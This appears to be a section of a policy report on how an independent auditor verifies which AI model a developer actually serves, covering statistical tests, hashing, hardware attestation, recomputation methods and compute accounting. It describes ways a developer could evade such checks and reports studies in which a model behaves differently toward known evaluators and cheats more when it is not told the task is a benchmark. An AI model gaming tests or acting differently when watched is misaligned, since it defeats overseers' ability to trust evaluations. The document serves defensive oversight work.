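A test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm on one in 20 checks of an unchanged model, so daily testing gives about 18 false alarms a year. At a 0.1% error rate, daily testing gives about one every three years. But an IVO will probably want to test several products, subscription plans and regions. If it tests 20 combinations a day, even a 0.1% error rate gives about seven false alarms a year.

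A stricter limit also makes real changes harder to catch. The IVO can instead keep the 5% limit and repeat the test with fresh answers whenever it raises an alarm. Requiring three alarms in a row cuts the error rate to 0.05³, or about one false alarm every 22 years with daily tests. A test that catches a change 77.4% of the time would raise all three alarms on 46% of days, so the IVO would still have about a 96% chance of catching a lasting change within five days.

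The three rounds are not fully independent, as this calculation assumes, because they all use the same baseline. If that baseline is unrepresentative, the repeats will tend to raise the same alarm as the first round. Using a large baseline reduces this problem, as does reserving part of it for the repeats.

An IVO can also combine evidence over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general method, which is to keep a running score and raise the alarm the first time it exceeds a limit. The limit is chosen to keep false alarms rare while the model is unchanged. A slight change may produce slightly odd results every day without looking suspicious on any one day, and a running score detects this. Leshin and colleagues eventually caught the small change in temperature this way.

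The IVO should choose and write down its prompts, limit and rule for repeats before the first test. Otherwise, someone tired of investigating alarms can find a reason to raise the limit.

### When only some answers come from a different model

If a developer sends a share p of requests to another model, the chance that at least one of n independent requests reaches that model is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, an auditor needs 299 requests when p is 1%, 29 when it is 10%, and 373 when it is 0.8%, the share of requests that Anthropic misrouted in early August 2025. Dividing three by p gives approximately the number needed.

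Those requests have to be independent. If the developer routes by user, as in the example where a tenth of users reach a newer version, 300 questions from one account count as only one request, so the IVO would need 29 accounts.

Getting an answer from the other model is also much easier than recognising it. If the assessed model never got a question right and the newer one always did, a single correct answer would reveal the newer model. But if the assessed model gets the question right even 1% of the time, 300 attempts will produce about three correct answers without any substitution.

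Without such a question, the IVO has to rely on the overall pattern of the answers, where a small share from another model is very hard to detect. The matching-token test measures a squared distance, so if a fifth of the answers come from another model, the result is a twenty-fifth of what it would be if they all did. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit copy of a large Llama, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate.

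The random noise in the result shrinks in proportion to the number of answers. Detecting a 20% share as reliably as a full replacement would therefore take roughly 25 times as many answers, 6,250 instead of 250. A 1% share would take 10,000 times as many, or 2.5 million. At $0.14 per 250 answers, those 2.5 million would cost about $1,400. An IVO could afford that occasionally, but it could hardly collect that many answers unnoticed.

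*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models and the "relays" that pass customers' requests on to them, and it scores its test partly on how accurately it estimates the share of substituted answers. That estimate would be more useful to an IVO than a plain alarm, because substitution in 1% of traffic may be a routing fault, while substitution in 50% amounts to a new product.

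### How to confirm an alarm

When a test indicates that a model has changed, the IVO should first check its own equipment. When Zhu and colleagues applied the matching-token test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. As a precaution, the IVO can run the same prompts and software on an open model that it hosts itself. If that model also seems to have changed, the fault is in the IVO's own setup.

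Next, the IVO should repeat the test with new answers collected from a different account and region. If only one account shows the change, the developer may be trying out a new version on some users.

Whether the change lasts also matters. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. This rule excludes most chance results and brief faults, but it would also have excluded Grok's 16-hour episode. An IVO should keep the answers it collects during short disturbances and ask about the disturbances later, even if it does not reopen its assessment.

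Several developers sell the same model through more than one cloud company, so comparing platforms helps distinguish new weights from a server fault. If the answers change on only one platform, the cause is probably the hardware or software there. If they change on every platform on the same day, new weights are more likely. Leshin and colleagues publish such comparisons. In late 2025, their system flagged one company's endpoint for Moonshot's Kimi K2 at nearly every check, while Moonshot's own endpoint for the model stayed stable.

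The last step is to find out what happened, and sometimes the explanation is public. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues found matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Leshin and colleagues instead asked Parasail, a hosting company, about an alarm in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier.

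Unlike a university researcher, who can only ask, an IVO can demand the deployment log for the hours around the alarm and check the change register for a matching entry. If there is one, the IVO knows the register works. If there isn't, it can ask about a specific time and product rather than raise a general suspicion. In the meantime, it can run a short retest of the safety evaluations most likely to be affected.

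### What outside tests miss

Detecting a change in the model doesn't show whether the risk has gone up. If the test detects no change, that is only weak evidence that the risk hasn't gone up. For example, a developer could remove a filter for dangerous biology questions without changing any answers in the test, because a one-letter prompt or a line from Wikipedia will never trigger that filter.

To catch that, the IVO has to send requests that the filter should block. In the sample register entry, a filter goes from blocking 99% of dangerous requests to blocking 97%. If the IVO sent different requests each time, it would need about 770 before and 770 after for an 80% chance of noticing the change. It needs far fewer if it sends the same ones again. If the filter scores a given text the same way every time, resending about 150 requests that it blocked before gives a 95% chance that at least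 one now gets through.

An ordinary customer who sent 150 requests about pathogens would probably lose their account. An IVO can arrange an exemption, but then the developer knows which account belongs to the auditor and could keep the old filter on that account. The best compromise is probably to send the dangerous requests through the exempt account and harmless prompts through ordinary ones, and to check the filter's version in the deployment log.

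A developer that recognises the prompts in any of these tests can send them to the approved model, or it could replay that model's stored answers. The IVO should pay for ordinary accounts on several plans, keep its prompts secret, and use a different part of a large set each time. Real users' questions are harder to spot than the prompt "x", but tests that use them need more requests. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider, so an IVO also needs to check the weights themselves.

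An IVO cannot query a model that is closed to the public unless the developer gives it an account. It could ask for one and run the same tests, but only for a model it knows exists.

Detecting changes is further complicated if the model behaves differently for different people. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a study of this, *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude the names, email addresses and jobs of 280 people: 70 famous figures in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. They ran the tests in Claude Code, which normally shows the model the user's email address.

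Most of the effects were small. Claude's stated confidence that it would do what it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with famous AI figures than with ordinary people, and 5.0 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to treat the linguist Emily Bender's that way. On average, it refused famous AI figures about as often as ordinary people. The effects for the invented employees were weaker but in the same direction.

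Zhong and colleagues varied the user's identity but did not test whether models treat evaluators as a separate group. However, many evaluators are well-known safety researchers, and the effects were largest for such researchers. Claude also rarely mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning would not reveal the problem.

Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of six models for OpenAI, found that just saying "this is an evaluation" made no significant difference, but saying what the evaluation measured made a large one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was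 part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1. This second study was a couple of days' work on one task, and its author calls it "very tentative", but it suggests that the effect can change from one model version to the next.

A model that behaves differently for auditors can pass a two-sample test if it treats them the same way both times, even if its behavior toward other users has changed. The test can also raise a false alarm if, for example, a famous safety researcher collects the baseline and a junior colleague does the retest, because the same model may answer them differently. The IVO should therefore keep the name, email address and stored memory identical in both rounds. It should also occasionally send the same prompts on the same day from an account with no link to AI safety, and compare the two sets of answers with the same test.

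## How to verify from inside which model is running

An IVO with access to the developer's premises can record exactly which files it assessed, then check whether those files are producing the answers that users get. It does not have to infer from the answers which model is running.

### Hashing the assessed system

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

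To hash model weights, a program can build a Merkle tree by splitting the file into pieces, hashing each piece, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. At two gigabytes a second, one processor core would need about 17 minutes to hash a two-terabyte model, and several cores could share the work. Anyone can download an open model's weights and repeat the calculation. For a closed model, the IVO should calculate the hash itself from the copy it tested, because a hash supplied by the developer might belong to a different file.

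The system prompt, the filters and their thresholds, the routing rules, the tool definitions and the serving software each need their own hash, so that a mismatch shows which part has changed. The developer can enter these hashes in the change register. The serving software matters because a compiler fault in 2025 changed the answers of Anthropic's Claude while the weights stayed the same.

Some details need care:

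- A filter threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 possible values at two decimal places, so an outsider could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.
- A developer may store one model in different number formats for different chips. Each format has its own hash, and the IVO has to approve each one.
- If the system prompt includes today's date, the IVO should hash the template without the date.

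A hash cannot show how large or risky a change is. Fixing a typo in the prompt changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole prompt. A mismatch is a reason to find out what changed, and the criteria for reassessment then determine what the IVO has to do.

### Hardware attestation

Matching hashes on a disk do not show that the approved files are the ones serving users. Hardware attestation helps close that gap by having a chip sign a statement about what its machine has loaded. It works as follows:

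1. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a server starts, its processor hashes the software it loads.
3. That software hashes the weights, prompt and settings as it loads them, and adds the results to the record.
4. The IVO sends a random number. The server returns a signed statement that contains this number and the hashes, so it cannot reuse an old statement.
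5. The IVO traces the signature back to the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those from its assessment.

Step 3 needs software designed for the purpose. The graphics chip (GPU) that runs the model also signs a report, but according to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), that report covers the GPU's identity, its firmware version and whether it supports confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data while the chip processes it. The IVO must therefore review the loading software, which could otherwise be written to hash the approved weights and then load different ones.

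In *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, the checker verifies the processor's signature through an Intel service and separately confirms that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper chip in confidential mode. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. An IVO could use a similar list of versions it has approved itself.

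Until recently, confidential computing on GPUs was too limited for frontier models, which run on many GPUs at once. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described it as a single-GPU technology. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that encrypt the links between several GPUs and attest to the whole arrangement. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The same survey lists several smaller companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI Cloud, that already sell confidential inference (inference means running a trained model to produce answers).

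The IVO has to trust the chip maker, the maker's firmware and the physical security of the machine. Physical security is the weakest point, because confidential computing mainly protects customers from a cloud company's software, whereas here a developer that wants to cheat may own the data centre. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, extracts signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs access to the machine's memory modules, which a developer has in its own data centre. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make such an attack harder to hide.

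Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it. A developer with 10,000 servers could attest to 9,000 and run something else on the rest. Customers' software could prevent this by refusing to connect to any server without a valid attestation.

The closest anyone has come to using hardware attestation in an audit is a trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. They ran evaluations inside protected NVIDIA H100 GPUs so that neither side had to reveal its secrets to the other, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trial used only small, non-production systems. Hardware attestation belongs to the highest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

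### Recomputing logged answers

An IVO can also sample answers that users received and check whether the assessed weights would have produced them. Running each prompt again and comparing the two answers is not enough, because identical weights can give different answers.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU keeps more digits but has the same problem, and the order in which it adds depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later word then depends on that choice. *DiFR*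 (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable word.

A better check runs the prompt and the logged answer together through the assessed weights and compares the model's calculations with the log at each word. A small difference at one word cannot change the text used to calculate the next, because that text always comes from the log. The check is also much faster than generating the answer, since the GPU can process all the words at once.

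#### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares the intermediate numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. The resulting fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. The checker recalculates the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. The answer fails if more than 38 differ.

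In honest runs on different GPUs and software, the count never exceeded 28. It was at least 67 when someone had altered the prompt and at least 125 when a different model had produced the answer. The method made no errors in these tests, which used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Recording the fingerprints added about a quarter of a millisecond per token on a 13-billion-parameter model.

TOPLOC can miss changes that matter to an IVO. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect. A provider could also have a cheaper model write an answer, then run the text through the approved model and save the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint would be genuine even though the approved model had not written the answer.

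#### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues' method addresses this trick by checking how the model chose each token (a word or part of a word). A model scores every possible next token. In the selection method they study, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a checker who has the seed can recreate the noise and make the same choice. In their tests, the checker and the provider chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker measures how far the logged token's total falls below that of its own choice, then averages these gaps over many tokens.

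The number of tokens needed depends on the change. With the limit set so that an honest provider fails 1% of the time, the test could reliably detect:

- a model rounded to four bits, within about 300 tokens
- a wrong seed, within 100 to 500 tokens
- rounding to eight bits in the model's short-term memory of the conversation, usually within 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the basic version of the test could reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the provider and the checker used the same set-up, but not when they might be using different GPUs.

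A second version compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, and detected four-bit rounding from two tokens. But as with TOPLOC, these values do not show that the model generated the words.

The basic method adds nothing to the provider's computing costs, and checking costs at most a few dollars per million tokens at the prices Karvonen and colleagues assume. The checker needs the weights, the seeds and the exact rule for choosing words. Outsiders can therefore use the method only on open models, but an IVO could run it on a closed model at the developer's premises. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts words for a larger one to accept or reject.

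The main experiments cover copies that are cheaper to run and faulty settings, but an IVO also worries about retraining that adds a dangerous skill. Such retraining might leave most ordinary answers unchanged. The developer could make the check much stricter by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Every result should then match exactly on the same type of chip, and the IVO could treat any difference as a fault to explain.

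TOPLOC has worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a live training run on computers belonging to strangers. The organisers used TOPLOC to check the computers' work and penalised invalid results. Nobody could predict which results they would check, so cheating on any of them was risky.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that binds it to specific weights. For each answer, it then turns the model's calculation into equations and encodes the numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a false calculation is almost certain to fail when the checker tests a few random points.

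The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that one GPU can prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in under four minutes.

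A proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it.

Proving every answer would take far too much computing, but an IVO needs proofs for only a sample. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the developer's computing.

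More seriously, their proofs cover a slightly different model. These systems replace the usual rounded arithmetic with exact whole numbers, which changes some of the answers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a similar system and reports that FlashProve's most probable next token differed from the original model's at 7–9% of positions in two sets of text. The figure was 14% for Sable's own version of a Qwen model. An honest developer that used normal arithmetic for its customers could therefore fail a strict proof. FlashProve can check a whole stored answer against a looser standard, but by default it proves only one token.

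Sable proves whole answers, including random word choices, at 41 to 50 times the cost of producing them. On a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs about six cents. But Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct all the weights from about 19,000 proofs, so a company with a closed model could not hand out proofs freely. The checker must also see the full system prompt.

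*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from normal production software while hiding both the prompt and the weights, but so far it has done this mainly for small models. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

An IVO that can work where the weights are stored has little need for proofs, because recomputing an answer takes less computing time than producing it did. Proofs are more useful to people the developer won't give that access, such as customers or a foreign government. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

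Public records show no audit that has used any of these four methods to check a frontier model in production.

| Method | What it can establish | Extra computing | Furthest use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Minutes per model | Routine in software distribution |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded the assessed files | Under 7%, and near zero for a larger model | Commercial services, and a trial of evaluation tools on small systems |
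| Recomputation | The assessed weights and settings fit a logged answer | Less than producing each sampled answer again | A live training run, and spot checks on companies that host an open model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed whole-number version of the model fits an answer | About 40 to 95 times the cost of each answer proved | Open-source prototypes |

### A monthly sample, worked through

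Suppose that, in the March example, the developer never registers the newer model that a tenth of its users reach.

For every answer, the developer's servers log the time, the product, the full input with its system prompt, the answer, the seed and other settings, a TOPLOC fingerprint, the filter's score, and the hashes of the weights and software in use. The log stays on the developer's premises. Every hour, a program combines the new entries in a Merkle tree and sends the tree's final hash to the IVO. These hashes add up to about 24 kilobytes a month. They reveal nothing about customers, but they let the IVO detect whether the developer has since altered an entry.

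On 1 April the IVO draws 3,000 entries. To show that neither side rigged the draw, it picks them with a public random number issued after the last hash arrived, such as one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By the sampling formula for outside tests, 3,000 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one from a model that handles 0.1% of traffic.

The IVO recomputes all 3,000 on a disconnected machine at the developer's site. Its staff see the scores but not the conversations. At 2,000 tokens each, including the prompt, the sample totals six million tokens. Processing it would cost $60 even at $10 per million tokens, far less than the staff time.

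With a 1% false-positive rate, about 30 answers would fail by chance. In this example, the newer model adds about 290 more failures, so the problem is obvious. A model that handled 0.1% of traffic would add only about three, and the total would look normal. The IVO should therefore also measure how badly each answer fails. TOPLOC's results suggest this would work, since answers from the claimed model had at most 28 differences and answers from other models had at least 125.

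The IVO then reruns the failed answers on the type of chip that first produced them, and tries every other version in the register.

| Result | Likely cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The answer passes on the original type of chip | Rounding | The IVO records the result and closes the case |
| It matches another registered version | A routing fault or an unreported routing change | The developer counts the affected users, and the IVO reassesses if the version was not approved for them |
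| The weights match, but the prompt or filter score does not | An unreported prompt or filter change | A short retest, or a partial reassessment if a safeguard is weaker |
| It matches nothing in the register | An unregistered model or a damaged log | The developer has three days to supply files that reproduce the answer |

The roughly 290 answers match nothing, so the IVO asks for the files. If the developer supplies them, the IVO can assess the newer model in April, five months before its next scheduled report. If the developer cannot or will not supply them, the IVO should treat its approval as no longer valid and file an out-of-cycle report. The contract should set the three-day limit in advance so that the developer cannot respond to a mismatch by starting a long technical argument.

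### When the log is incomplete

A dishonest developer could leave the newer model's answers out of the log, or log an answer from the approved model in place of the one the user received. The IVO can test for both by using the product through ordinary accounts, saving the answers and later asking for the matching log entries. The 29 accounts needed to detect a model served to a tenth of users would also be enough to detect a log that omits those users. The IVO can also compare the token count in the log with the count on customers' bills.

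Some gaps are legitimate. Business customers often have contracts that forbid the developer from keeping their conversations, so the IVO has nothing to recompute later. In those cases, the IVO could run the check within minutes of the answer, before the servers delete the text, or it could rely on attestation instead.

A model that only the developer's staff use is harder to find. If it is not in the register and its servers write no log, none of the four methods will reveal it, because each of them checks a system that somebody has declared.

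### Accounting for all the computing

To look for undeclared systems, the IVO would count all of the developer's chips, work out how much computing they could have done, subtract the work recorded in the logs, and ask about the remainder.

It is difficult to do this precisely enough. The developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example has about 440 million chip-hours in six months. If the IVO could account for 90% of them, the remaining 44 million would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than half the threshold that defines a frontier model in US bills. Accounting for 99% would still leave enough for 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is ample for fine-tuning.

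Explaining even 90% would be hard. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a log of 10¹⁵ tokens accounts for 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 140 million chip-hours at the speed assumed in that example. But chips that generate answers one token at a time spend much of their time idle while data loads from memory, so the same work could take several times as long. The IVO could not distinguish slow service from a hidden project using the totals alone.

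*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes measuring the computation more directly. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between machines, and isolated computers would recompute a random sample. This is meant to link every pass through a model to a particular chip and time, so that a model not on the approved list would stand out. The proposal also covers how to tell training from inference, and adds physical monitoring to make evasion harder.

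Modern training makes that distinction harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers and is rewarded for the high-scoring ones. In INTELLECT-2, separate computers generated the answers through ordinary inference. A developer could describe this inference as internal testing, so the accounts would also have to record where the answers went.

Researchers are also working on proofs of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take by timing individual operations on one type of GPU and adding up the results for models of various sizes. This is still far from proving a complete frontier training run. Even a perfect proof would show only that a declared run happened as described, and the developer could still have carried out an undeclared run on different chips.

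Full compute accounting of this kind exists only in papers, although companies keep ordinary records of how they use their chips. Brundage and colleagues include compute accounting backed by cryptographic records in their third assurance level. Their fourth level adds destructive tests of chips for tampering and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted-for computing. Until such systems exist, an IVO looking for a small, undeclared internal model will have to rely mainly on surprise visits, interviews and employees who are willing to talk.
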